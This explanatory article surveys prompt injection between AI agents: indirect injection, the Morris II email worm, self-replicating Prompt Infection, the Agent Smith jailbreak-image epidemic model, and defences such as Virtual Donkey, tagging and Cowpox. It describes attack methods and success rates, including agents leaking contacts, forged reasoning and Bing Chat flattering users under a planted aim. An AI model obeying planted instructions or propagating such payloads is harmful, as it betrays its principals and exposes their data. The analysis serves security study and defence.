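# AI agents that attack other AI agents

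## How one AI agent's output can steer another

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Given a task, it can search the web, edit files, run code or send email, and look at the result before it takes the next step. Nobody has checked most of the text it reads along the way, and some of that text now comes from other agents, such as email replies, notes in shared documents and comments in code. If one agent's output contains an instruction and another agent follows it, the writer of the instruction has gained some control over the second agent through the text it reads, without tampering with its software. Security researchers demonstrated this on a mock email program in 2023.

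### The loop, the context and the files

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the inside of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Two parts do the work: the model, which takes in text and produces text, and the harness, the ordinary software around it. (Bolin uses "harness" for all of that software. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, call the part that adds tools and memory the "scaffold".)

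The harness combines the user's request with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. Because the model cannot carry out the call itself, the harness does so, appends the output to the text it sent before, and queries the model again with the longer text. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call.

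Engineers call this accumulating text the context, and its maximum length the context window. A web page the agent fetched in round three is normally still in the context in round forty, a few thousand words from the user's request. When the context grows too long, Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

The model retains nothing between sessions, so the harness keeps files. According to *Agent runtime*, a documentation page for the open-source agent OpenClaw, the harness inserts several files into the system prompt at the start of every new session. They include SOUL.md, which sets the agent's persona and limits, and MEMORY.md, its long-term memory. The template in OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* includes the line "These files are your continuity." The model is supposed to give the system prompt priority over everything else in its context. So if the agent copies a sentence from a web page into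 MEMORY.md, that sentence has more authority in the next session than it had when the agent first read it.

### Why a model does not reliably separate data from instructions

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published experiments in which he asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to translate a text into French. The text contained an instruction to ignore the translation and print something else, and GPT-3 followed it. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on databases in which a carelessly written program pastes a visitor's input into a database command, and the database executes part of the input. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never treats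 the input as a command.

Willison hoped for something similar for language models. Four days later, in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew of no reliable defence. In April 2023 he added to his first post that separate channels looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on current architectures.

It is hard to stop a language model from following instructions hidden in data because it processes both in the same way, by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. A database engine, by contrast, handles commands and data separately. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV asking for approval, and the model may act on it.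 David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this problem.

Developers label the text that a model receives. In OpenAI's interface, each item in the context has a role, and system text ranks above developer text, which ranks above user text. Developers also train models to treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. But *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice that does not create a hard security boundary.

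On the principle there is a piece of mathematics. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, ask how well anyone could tell trusted from untrusted text by looking only at the model's internal representation of it. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

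P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the representations of the two kinds of text lie. It runs from 0 (identical distributions, so that guessing is a coin flip) to 1 (no overlap and no errors). At a TV of 0.9 the best possible detector is still wrong 5% of the time.

The overlap is certain at the model's input, because a word like "write" gets the same vector whether it comes from the developer or from a stranger. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the overlap continues deeper in the model, where each word's vector also reflects the words around it. This assumption matters most in practice, because the choice to call a tool depends on those deeper layers. Their result also doesn't cover systems in which separate software, beyond the model's control, decides whether an action may go ahead. It rules out only perfect protection and includes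 no estimate of how often attacks on real agents work.

In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how role labels and writing style affect a model's internal representation of who is speaking. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In this conversation, the style of the text affected the model's internal representation more than the labels did. The classifier identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with 85% probability when the original labels were in place, 83% when all labels were removed, and 85% when the whole conversation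 was labelled as the user's words.

This matters for attacks because a model treats text that passes for a trusted role as if it came from that role. Ye and colleagues gave an agent a web page to summarise, with a hidden order to upload a secret file. Five of their six models, all from 2025, followed a plain version of the order in at most 2% of attempts; gpt-oss-20b did so in 26%. When they added text in the style of the model's own reasoning, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the victim does what the attacker wants) rose to between 56% and 70%. In their chat experiments, rewording such forged reasoning to remove the style but keep the argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, which is good evidence that the attack worked because of the style. Newer models may well resist these particular forgeries. But five of the six models had looked nearly immune to the plain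 version, so resistance to familiar attacks is weak evidence of resistance to unfamiliar ones.

Even a perfect boundary would not fully protect an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work when the agent follows no foreign instruction, for instance through the values it passes to a tool. An invoice with a false account number could lead an agent to pay the wrong account, even if the invoice contains no hidden command.

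### Indirect injection, and the worm foreseen in 2023

In Goodside's experiments, the attacker typed directly into the model. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Endres and colleagues described what they called indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker has no direct contact with the model and plants text where the model will later read it. The target is then an assistant working for someone else.

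A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what it was trained to refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. It differs from an indirect injection, though attackers often combine the two. An indirect injection may contain an ordinary request, such as to send an email, but the request doesn't come from the agent's principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for. Training a model to refuse dangerous content therefore does little to stop an injection whose content appears harmless.

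Greshake and colleagues tried their attacks on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on mock applications they built around OpenAI's models. One mock application could read mail, look up the address book and send mail. When it received a message with a planted instruction, it forwarded the message to the user's contacts, where other models might read it. The researchers called the instruction a computer worm. In another test, the model stored part of an injection in its long-term memory. The researchers reset it, and it behaved normally until a user asked it to recall the last conversation, when the injection took effect again. They listed the spread of injections from agent to agent as a topic for future research.

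These demonstrations showed only that the attacks were possible. The mock tools returned prepared content and did not interact with real systems, and Greshake and colleagues did not measure success rates, though they say the first draft of an attack text often worked.

### Four routes from agent to agent

Few companies deliberately build large networks of agents. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in mid-2026 and found that designed coordination between agents was rare outside coding tools, but that different employees' agents could come into contact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. For now, this unplanned contact may be a more important way for one agent to steer another than designed coordination.

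**Direct message.** One agent sends text to another by email, in a chat, or over a dedicated protocol such as Google's Agent-to-Agent (A2A). *The Agentic Kill Chain* (Piccardo, Italiano and Martino, 2026) notes that A2A verifies which agent is calling but cannot judge whether the request makes sense coming from that agent. An agent compromised by prompt injection still holds valid credentials, so it passes the identity check.

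One agent can steer another by writing to a document, code repository or common memory that the other reads later. The gap can be an hour or a month, so the two never need to run at the same time. An agent's own MEMORY.md is a special case, in which the same agent writes the file and reads it on a later day.

Anyone can publish a web page, and an agent with permission to post can leave text for any agent that visits, usually without knowing which ones will. Greshake and colleagues found that text on a page could steer Bing Chat while remaining invisible to the person viewing the page.

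**Installed tool or skill.** Many agents use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard from Anthropic. Whoever controls the server that provides a tool can put any text into the agent's context through an approved channel. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent installs to gain an ability. One agent can steer another by publishing or editing a skill that the other installs. Separating data from instructions doesn't protect against such a skill even in theory, because an agent is supposed to follow its skills.

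### One newsletter and two assistants

Suppose Anna and Ben each have an assistant that handles routine mail. Ben himself forwards Anna a garden centre's newsletter and asks which Saturday would suit her for a visit. The newsletter includes a request for any assistant that answers the message to recommend tulips.

Anna's harness fetches the mail and places it in the context as tool output. Ben's question and the request in the newsletter now appear a few lines apart with the same label. A rule against acting on any tool output wouldn't work, because the assistant's job is to answer Ben's question. The model has to work out from the wording which request to follow. If it gets this wrong, the draft proposes a Saturday and recommends tulips, and the harness sends it, perhaps after asking Anna to approve a reply that looks friendly.

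Ben's assistant then reads the answer, which comes from an address Ben knows and contains nothing that links the tulips to the newsletter. The assistant adds tulips to Ben's shopping list. The garden centre has changed what Ben's assistant does through an agent it had no access to.

That is one hop, in which a payload (the text that carries the attack) passes from one agent to the next. The chain stops there because the recommendation contains no request to pass it on. If the newsletter had included an instruction for assistants to repeat the request itself, Ben's assistant might have sent it further. The self-copying prompts that researchers built in 2024 work on this principle.

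A longer chain of assistants offers less protection than one might expect. If each assistant acts on such a line one time in five, and the two fail independently, the tulips reach Ben's list one time in twenty-five. But both assistants may well run on the same model, and Reid and colleagues warn that many agents built to one specification share its flaws. In the extreme case, where both assistants fail on exactly the same texts, the tulips reach the list one time in five.

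### Who attacks, who carries, who suffers

The garden centre wrote the line, Anna's assistant passed it on, and Ben's assistant acted on it in a way that harmed Ben. The roles of author, carrier and victim can overlap. For example, an agent that leaks its own principal's files while forwarding the payload is both carrier and victim. The carrier typically acts within its permissions, but it lets someone who has no legitimate access benefit from its own. Security engineers call this weakness a confused deputy.

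Either a person or an AI can write the manipulative text. In experiments by Ye and colleagues, a separate language model wrote the forged reasoning using a few examples of the target's style, though researchers set the task and chose the goal. People and AI can also share the writing. In one test, Greshake and colleagues planted only a general aim, to persuade the user without arousing suspicion, and Bing Chat produced the small talk and flattery on its own.

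These cases are hard for the victim to tell apart. Ben's records show a message from Anna's assistant. Tracing that message back to the newsletter requires Anna's records, and is possible only if her harness logged what the assistant read before it replied.

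## 2024: Prompts that copy themselves between AI assistants

In March 2024, *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) described tests of an email that told AI assistants to repeat it. The researchers named it Morris II, after the worm that a Cornell student released in 1988 and that disrupted perhaps a tenth of the computers then on the internet. They also measured how often the email spread, which Greshake and colleagues had not done for their mock assistant. In October, *Prompt Infection* (Lee and Tiwari, 2024) reported how often self-copying prompts spread among agents that work as a team.

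### Replication, payload, propagation

The main form of Morris II spreads only if the model repeats the attack text in its answer. The email contains a jailbreak, in this case a role-play, and an instruction to write out the same passage in every reply. Cohen and colleagues express this as

G(w ‖ x ‖ y) → payload ‖ x

where G is the model, x is the attack text, w and y are the ordinary text around it, and ‖ joins two pieces of text. Since x comes out unchanged, the next model that reads the answer gets the same instruction as the first.

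Cohen and colleagues call the result of the harmful task the payload, though the word usually means the whole text that carries an attack. In the main test, the model had to collect email addresses and phone numbers from the other emails in its context and add them to the reply.

The last step, propagation, needs no trick, because the email program around the model sends replies as part of its normal operation, though the model itself cannot send mail. The program also sets the recipient, so the stolen data goes to whoever the victim is writing to and never to the attacker. In a later version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim of such a theft as embarrassing the users.

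### How one email lies dormant and then spreads

A mailbox is usually too large for a model's context, so many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The assistant converts each stored email into a list of numbers, called an embedding, that represents what the email is about. When it drafts a reply, it converts the incoming message in the same way and adds the stored emails whose embeddings are most similar to the context.

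Suppose an attacker emails Anna. Her program stores the email, which may sit unused for weeks. Then Ben emails Anna about a similar subject. The program retrieves the attacker's email as background, and the model follows the instruction in it. The reply to Ben contains a copy of the attack text and some addresses from Anna's other mail. Ben's program stores the reply, which infects his mailbox too.

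Cohen and colleagues call this a "zero-click" attack because Anna doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. But as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out, the attack still requires her program to store, retrieve and process the hostile email automatically. If Anna reads her drafts before they go out, she will probably notice a list of phone numbers at the bottom.

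A second variant, which did not need retrieval, targeted an assistant that sorted incoming mail into spam, mail to answer and mail to forward. Cohen and colleagues slightly altered the pixels of a picture in an advertisement, and LLaVA, a small open model that can read images, then classified the advertisement as mail to forward instead of spam. This variant spreads as soon as it arrives, but the attacker needs access to the internals of the model or of a similar enough one. The researchers assumed that it would spread and measured only which contacts LLaVA chose.

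### How often Morris II worked

For the first version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues built a simple email client and filled it with 50 emails from one author's account. They tested GPT-4 and Gemini Pro with 5 to 50 emails in the context. With 5 to 15 emails, Gemini Pro copied the text and leaked data every time the attack email was in the context, but the program retrieved that email for only 5% to 10% of incoming messages. With 35 to 50 emails, retrieval rose to between 65% and 100%, but copying and leaking together succeeded at most 30% of the time. The worm spread most often at context sizes between these ranges, once in every two to five emails. GPT-4 showed a similar pattern, though the paper gives two conflicting ranges for it at the largest contexts.

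The later version has a better test. Cohen and colleagues took 100 emails from each of 20 employees in the Enron archive, a public collection of the failed energy company's mail, and added the worm to each mailbox. Gemini 1.5 Flash then wrote 3,000 drafts. With 20 emails in the context, about one in five replies and one in five drafts expanded from a user's text carried both the worm and stolen data. Drafts written from a subject line alone carried both less often, because the program retrieved the worm less often.

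I would not apply the figure of one in five to ordinary mailboxes, because 20 emails were a fifth of everything these mailboxes held. In a mailbox of 20,000 emails, the program would have far more emails to choose from when filling the context. Attackers can improve their odds by choosing what the worm's opening text is about. When the program retrieved 70% of the mailbox, it included a worm that opened with a description of Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that opened with friendly congratulations 19.5% of the time. The researchers counted only exact copies as successes, so they may have missed altered copies that would have worked.

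The worm copied itself reliably when the researchers passed it through chains of 20 mailboxes, placing it in the context at every hop. It copied itself and leaked data more than 90% of the time up to the eleventh hop, but the rate fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on the size of the context. With ten emails in the context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed near 100% throughout and Gemini 1.5 Pro ended at 64%. The stolen data was less reliable. With the same number of emails, 26% of the addresses that Gemini 1.5 Flash listed did not appear in the emails, often because the model had constructed an address from a name.

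Whether such a worm grows also depends on how much mail people send. If one attempt in five succeeds, a mailbox that sends ten AI-written replies to ten uninfected people infects two of them on average. The peer-reviewed version, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025), *Here Comes the AI Worm*, renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each compromised client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. That rate applies to the email system they tested, and it would be lower in an office where people edit their drafts.

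### The Virtual Donkey

A worm must copy itself, so part of the assistant's output matches part of its input. Cohen and colleagues built a detector that looks for this match, called the Virtual Donkey after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It compares each draft with every email in the context, using three standard measures of textual overlap, and passes the highest score on each measure to a small classifier. If the classifier raises an alarm, the user decides whether to send the draft. The detector is fast and takes little compute because it needs no further call to a language model.

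In the paper's main result, the detector caught every worm (a true positive rate of 1.0) and raised a false alarm on 1.5% of harmless drafts (a false positive rate of 0.015). But half of the test drafts contained worms. If one draft in 10,000 contained a worm, the same detector would raise about 150 false alarms for each worm it caught.

The headline result also comes from emails and an attack text like those the classifier had trained on. The researchers then tried other material. They report results at the classifier's default threshold, and at a threshold set so that it misses no worm:

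| Test material | Worms caught, default | False alarms, default | False alarms when it misses no worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same attack, Enron mail | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Reply in the style of a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Advertising | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 other jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

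At the default threshold, the detector performs well except on the Clinton emails. The claim that it catches everything does not hold when the material changes. The last column may overstate the misses, though. The researchers labelled a draft as a worm whenever the attack email was in the context, and they describe no check that the model had copied it, so some of the "missed" worms may have been harmless replies.

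Cohen and colleagues did not test the Virtual Donkey against an attacker who knows about it. An obvious approach would be to have the model reword the instruction at each hop. This would reduce the overlap that the detector measures, but it might also break the worm. They present the Virtual Donkey as a way to make attacks harder, and I think that description is about right.

### Prompt Infection: reaching agents that read nothing from outside

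In a team of agents, often only one reads web pages or incoming mail, and the others receive its messages. Lee and Tiwari tested whether an attack could reach the others through that agent. Their attack text tells each agent to drop its task, do something harmful that fits its role, and pass the text on. It also includes a running note where each agent adds what it finds. In the data theft test, one agent reads a poisoned document, another adds customer records from a database, and a third, which can run code, sends the records to the attacker.

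For comparison, Lee and Tiwari wrote a version that doesn't replicate, in which the first agent only outputs a command for the second. They tested both versions on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 120 user requests across email, PDF and web tasks.

When every agent could see the whole conversation, replication was not essential, because later agents could read what the first had written. For scams, malicious links and manipulated content, the self-replicating version had a success rate about 14% higher with GPT-4o and was 209% more effective with GPT-3.5. In data theft with more than three agents, the version that did not copy itself did better, by about 8% on average. Lee and Tiwari think copying the text made a complicated task harder.

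When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the simpler version rarely got past the second agent. The self-replicating version still spread from agent to agent, though its success rate fell by about 20%. Hiding messages from agents that don't need them is therefore a useful precaution, but a weak one against text that copies itself.

The paper contradicts itself on whether stronger models are safer. It says GPT-3.5 is more resistant than GPT-4o, then a few lines later says GPT-4o is more resistant because it ignored 66% of self-replicating attacks, compared with 9% for GPT-3.5. Those percentages come from an analysis of why attacks failed, so they may be shares of the failures and not of all attempts. The paper better supports the narrower claim that, once it had accepted an attack, GPT-4o copied the text and carried out the task more accurately than GPT-3.5.

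### A simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also simulated towns of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that met in random pairs and talked, starting with one infected agent. On average, the infection reached every agent after 4.7 turns in a town of 10 and about 10.7 turns in a town of 50. It took little more than twice as long to spread through five times as many agents, as one would expect when each newly infected agent can infect others.

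Each agent drew on three memories at a time, chosen by relevance, recency and importance, and a language model rated the importance from 1 to 10. GPT-4o gave the attack text an average of 1.94, and the infection died out after three turns. Lee and Tiwari then added a line addressed to the rating model, which raised the average to 10, and the infection spread through the town. As with Morris II, the attack depended on what the memory system retrieved, but here the attacker could influence retrieval by raising the importance rating.

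Lee and Tiwari simulated infection in the town by overriding the agents' system instructions. This made the agents easier to infect, because it gave the hostile text more authority than it would normally have in a conversation.

### LLM tagging

Lee and Tiwari's proposed defence, LLM tagging, puts the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiving model can distinguish it from a user's request. Tagging alone lowered the attack success rate by only 5%. Ye and colleagues later found that role labels have little effect on how a model identifies who is speaking, which may help explain the small reduction.

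Combining defenses worked far better. Marking, which inserts a special symbol to set agents' text apart from the user's, stopped every attack until the researchers adapted the attack text, after which 76% succeeded. Adding tagging reduced that rate to zero. Tagging let 3% of attacks through when combined with an instruction never to modify the user's request, and 16% when combined with repeating the user's request around each agent's message.

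I would not rely on the zero success rate. Lee and Tiwari wrote their attacks by hand, and they warn that automatically generated ones can get past such defences. Marking alone had also reduced the success rate to zero until they adapted the attack. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 kinds of injection on a system of six agents, and four architectural defences cut the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%.

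### How later work judged the method

Both 2024 studies avoided attacking public services so as not to release a worm. Cohen and colleagues ran their victims as virtual machines on their own laptops, and Lee and Tiwari inserted hostile text into web pages only inside their simulation. As a result, neither team tested the filters and approval steps of a commercial assistant. The models they used are also old by now, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. When Cohen and colleagues reported Morris II to Google, the company classified the behaviour as intended, though its AI red team later asked for a meeting.

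In *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security dated 4 March 2024, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the worm "a natural extension of prompt injection" and was pleased to see it working. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025) goes further than the 2024 tests, which used only email, when it describes Morris II as fully autonomous and spreading through "document chains". *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* concludes more cautiously that the work shows feasibility, not an uncontrolled worm on public email systems.

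Later, *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) examined assistants already in production. A summary on the website Starlog says the published code includes a full demonstration of RAGworm on Google's Gemini Workspace, but a second-hand description is weak evidence that it worked.

By 2026, researchers treated the two studies as forerunners. *AgentWorm* (2026), which describes the worm also known as ClawWorm, claims that no earlier work had shown the whole chain of infection, lasting control and spread over several hops in a production-scale ecosystem. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) credits Morris II with showing that such worms were feasible and focuses on worms that survive in an agent's persistent files.

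*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) notes that self-replicating prompts are also limited because they do not work out a new method for each target. The paper's own worm uses a language model to find weaknesses in the machines it encounters, and it spread to an average of 20.4 machines in week-long laboratory runs. Morris II, by contrast, carries a fixed text or picture. The text version spreads only through assistants that store the text, retrieve it and follow its instructions, and the picture version spreads only through assistants that forward mail based on the model's output.

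## 2024: A jailbreak image that spreads through a simulated population

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated the spread of a jailbreak image through populations of up to a million agents. They used an equation like those in epidemiology to describe the spread and work out when an attack grows and when it dies out. Morris II, which came a month later, also had an image version, but Cohen and colleagues only assumed that it would spread.

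### Pairs, albums and one picture

Most of the simulated agents ran on LLaVA-1.5. Each had a short character description, a record of its last three chats and an album of ten pictures. The characters and pictures came from data on the video game *Animal Crossing*. For example, one agent was a snooty mouse with a picture of a zen cushion.

In each round, the simulation randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. Each questioner wrote a sentence describing a picture, and CLIP, a model that produces comparable embeddings of text and images, retrieved the closest match from the questioner's album. The questioner then sent its partner the picture and a question about it. The partner answered and saved the picture in its own album. Once an album was full, each new picture replaced the oldest one.

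The attack was an ordinary picture with small alterations. These alterations made CLIP rank it above the other pictures in the album whatever the questioner wrote, and made both agents produce a harmful sentence that the researchers had chosen in advance. Gu and colleagues found the alterations by adjusting the pixels step by step, using the internals of the models and 512 records of harmless chats. They changed either a narrow border or the whole picture, in which case the changes were barely visible.

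The questioner sends whatever CLIP retrieves, so an agent can spread the picture without misbehaving itself. In several runs where the alterations were very small, the picture kept spreading, but the agents changed the harmful sentence or added to it. Gu and colleagues did not count these agents as infected, because an infected agent had to produce the sentence word for word.

With larger alterations and 256 agents, one infected album was enough to infect 88% to 94% of the population at least once by round 16, and nearly all of it by round 24. An attacker who jailbreaks one agent per round would reach only an eighth of the agents in 32 rounds. Plain written instructions, whether in text or inside a picture, infected no agents. Morris II and Prompt Infection spread as plain text, but on much stronger models, so LLaVA-1.5 may have been too weak to follow such instructions.

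### The equation of spread

Gu and colleagues model the spread as

dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

where c is the share of agents that carry the picture and t is time in rounds. β is the chance that a questioner who carries the picture passes it to a partner who doesn't, and γ is the chance that a carrier loses it in a given round.

The first term counts new infections, and the second counts recoveries. A pair produces a new infection only if the questioner carries the picture and the answerer does not, which has probability c(1 − c). The first term is divided by two because there are half as many pairs as agents.

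While carriers are rare, 1 − c is close to 1, and c grows at a rate of β/2 − γ. So the picture spreads if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. If it spreads, the share of carriers levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, 75% of agents end up carrying the picture. Gu and colleagues use α for the share of carriers that misbehave at a given moment. If α is 0.95, about 71% of all agents misbehave in this case.

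Because the infection grows exponentially, a much larger population takes only slightly longer to infect. With β = 1 and γ = 0, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

### One infected agent in a million

Suppose one agent in a million carries the picture, every questioner who has it passes it on (β = 1), and nobody recovers (γ = 0). Solving the equation for the time at which half the agents carry it gives

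t = 2 ln((1 − c₀)/c₀) = 2 ln(999,999) ≈ 27.6

where c₀ is the starting share. Half the population is infected after about 28 rounds.

This is a little too fast for a simulation that runs in whole rounds. The equation treats time as continuous, so an agent infected halfway through a round starts infecting others immediately. In the simulation it has to wait for the next round, so the number of carriers can grow by at most about 50% per round, compared with 65% in the equation. When growth is counted round by round, half of the million agents are infected after 33 or 34 rounds.

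The paper's opening figure shows almost all of a million agents infected after 27 to 31 rounds, and its caption describes a single infected agent at the start. In the experiment, however, Gu and colleagues put the picture into 1,024 albums to save computing time, so about one in a thousand of the 1,048,576 agents carried it from the beginning. Even so, 32 rounds with that many agents take eight graphics processors nearly a month. With 1,024 carriers at the start, the round-by-round formula with β = 1 and γ = 0 predicts that 96.25% of agents will be infected at round 22, and in the simulation, 96.23% were.

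The very close fit supports the equation, but it does not show one agent infecting a million. Growing from one carrier to 1,024 would take about 17 more rounds. The runs with 256 agents did start from a single album, though, and they give little reason to expect a different outcome.

### The reproduction number

Epidemiologists summarise such a process with the reproduction number, the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes. In the simplest case, it is the number of contacts multiplied by the chance of transmission at each contact. An outbreak grows only while the reproduction number is above 1.

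If an infected assistant writes to six clean assistants before somebody notices and resets it, and one message in five infects its reader, the reproduction number is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2. A hundred infected assistants then lead to 120 new cases, then 144, and about 620 in the tenth generation. If a better filter lowers the chance of infection from 20% to 15%, the reproduction number falls to 0.9, the tenth generation has about 35 cases, and the outbreak ends after roughly a thousand infections, including the first hundred. Cutting the contacts from six to four while the chance stays at 20% lowers the reproduction number to 0.8, and the outbreak ends sooner.

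A small improvement is enough here only because the outbreak was close to the threshold. *AgentWorm* gives an example far above it, with five contacts per cycle and an attack success rate of 84%, so each infected agent causes 4.2 new infections per cycle. Lowering the success rate by five percentage points would still leave almost four. The paper assumes that people clean up 5% of infected agents per cycle, and by its formula, the worm would die out only if the success rate fell to about 1%.

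In *Agent Smith*, a carrier asks questions in half of all rounds and keeps the picture for 1/γ rounds on average, so the reproduction number is β/(2γ). The threshold β > 2γ means a reproduction number above 1. The album size gives a rough estimate of the reproduction number. A new picture leaves an album of ten after its owner has answered ten times, which takes about 20 rounds. The owner also asks about ten questions in that time, so if CLIP always retrieves the picture, one carrier infects about ten others early in the outbreak. With an album of two, it infects about two.

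The experiments match this estimate. In one series, 56% of agents were misbehaving at round 16 with two pictures per album, compared with 89% with ten. The smaller albums slowed the outbreak, but the reproduction number was still above 1, and infection reached 90% around round 23. Very large albums may help defenders slightly, because agents have more pictures to retrieve instead of the attack picture. In another series, infection at round 16 was 88% with six pictures per album and 78% with ten.

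### LLaVA and InstructBLIP in one population

Mixing two models in the population did not stop the jailbreak from spreading. Gu and colleagues tested this with 256 agents, half running LLaVA-1.5 and half InstructBLIP, another small open model. Almost all agents of both kinds were infected by the end.

This is weaker evidence against diversity than it appears. The researchers had optimised the picture against both models, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when an attacker knows only one. All the agents also used CLIP for retrieval, so even an agent whose model resisted the picture could have passed it on.

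The type of diversity matters too. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tested altered pictures on versions of LLaVA with different vision encoders, the component that converts an image into numbers for the language model. Pictures often worked on other encoders of the same family but rarely on those of another family, even when the language model was identical. Ten agents with different language models and the same encoder may therefore be less diverse than they look. (These attacks aimed only to cause some error, which is easier than causing a particular sentence.)

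If a picture works on only half of the agents, and the other half neither misbehave nor pass it on, the reproduction number halves. With albums of two, it falls from 2 to 1 and the outbreak stops growing, but with albums of ten, it falls from 10 to 5 and the outbreak still grows.

### What made the spread so easy

Random pairing keeps bringing carriers together with uninfected agents. If a million agents stood in a ring and each talked only to its two neighbours, the outbreak could gain at most two agents per round and would take about 250,000 rounds to reach half of them. Agents in an office are somewhere between these extremes. Most of them deal with the same few colleagues, so many of a carrier's contacts are already infected, but one agent that writes to the whole company could infect others faster than random pairing does. Gu and colleagues simulated only random pairs, though their rule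 that answerers can't infect questioners slows the spread.

The attacker also needs the exact parameters, or weights, of the model and of the retrieval system. Anyone can download those of LLaVA and CLIP, but companies keep the weights of most leading models secret. A picture optimised on an open model may still work on a closed one. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) optimised pictures on the open Qwen-VL, which led GPT-4o to give unsafe answers in 17% of attempts on average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 30% and Gemini 1.5 Pro in 35%. These models are old by now. The test also counted any unsafe answer as a success, whereas a picture like the one in *Agent Smith* must make the model write one particular sentence and must also be selected by the retrieval system. Its success rate on a system whose weights the attacker doesn't have would probably be lower.

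The albums stored each picture unchanged, so the thousandth copy was as effective as the first. Many real services resize or compress the images they receive. Gu and colleagues therefore added random resizing, flipping and JPEG compression to the simulation, and infection still climbed to around 90% before it began to fluctuate. For this test they allowed larger alterations to the picture and prepared it for these same three changes, so the result is weak evidence about services that process images in ways the attacker did not expect. An agent that describes a picture to its partner in words instead of sending the file would stop this attack.

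### Raising the recovery rate

Gu and colleagues pointed out that any defence that keeps β at or below 2γ will end the outbreak, but they left open how to build one. *Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made the first attempt, placing four defended agents in a population of 128. When one of them detects suspicious output, it creates a "cure", a harmless picture that CLIP ranks above the attack picture. Other agents then retrieve the cure and pass it on the same way they spread the attack picture.

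Without the defence, the share of agents misbehaving at the same time peaked at 99% or more. With it, the share peaked at between 55% and 78% and fell to 10% or less by about round 40. But the cure starts to spread only after the attack has reached a defended agent, and about 90% of agents were infected at some point. If one infection is enough to leak a password, recovering later doesn't help much. The cure also crowds out other pictures, so the agents' conversations become monotonous.

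*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a defence in which every agent checks itself before it talks to others. The agent simulates conversations between several invented characters, and if they keep choosing the same picture and saying similar things, it searches its album and deletes the suspicious part. In the main tests, at most 5.47% of agents were ever infected, compared with over 95% without the defence. The check roughly doubles the running time, and in a separate test the clean-up deleted about a fifth of the harmless pictures.

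In most runs no agents were infected, because the check removed the picture before the first conversation. An attacker who runs the first agent could leave the check out, but the equation suggests that the defence would still hold. In detection tests, the check identified at least 88% of infected agents. If it removes the picture from that share in every round, γ is about 0.88, and the reproduction number is at most 1/(2 × 0.88), or about 0.57. The attacker's agent would keep infecting its partners one at a time, but each outbreak would soon die out. A more careful attacker might design a picture that CLIP retrieves only some of the time, to make the simulated conversations look more varied. If the check missed it, a picture retrieved 30% of the time would still have a reproduction number of about 3 in an album of ten.

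## 2024 to 2026: Web pages written to manipulate AI readers

An attacker needed the weights of the victims' models to make the picture in *Agent Smith*, but anyone can publish a web page. Companies have a commercial reason to care how an AI assistant interprets their pages, because people may buy the products it recommends. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers measured how much a page's text can shift these recommendations, and security teams began counting the pages written to do so.

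### How a search agent gets from a question to an answer

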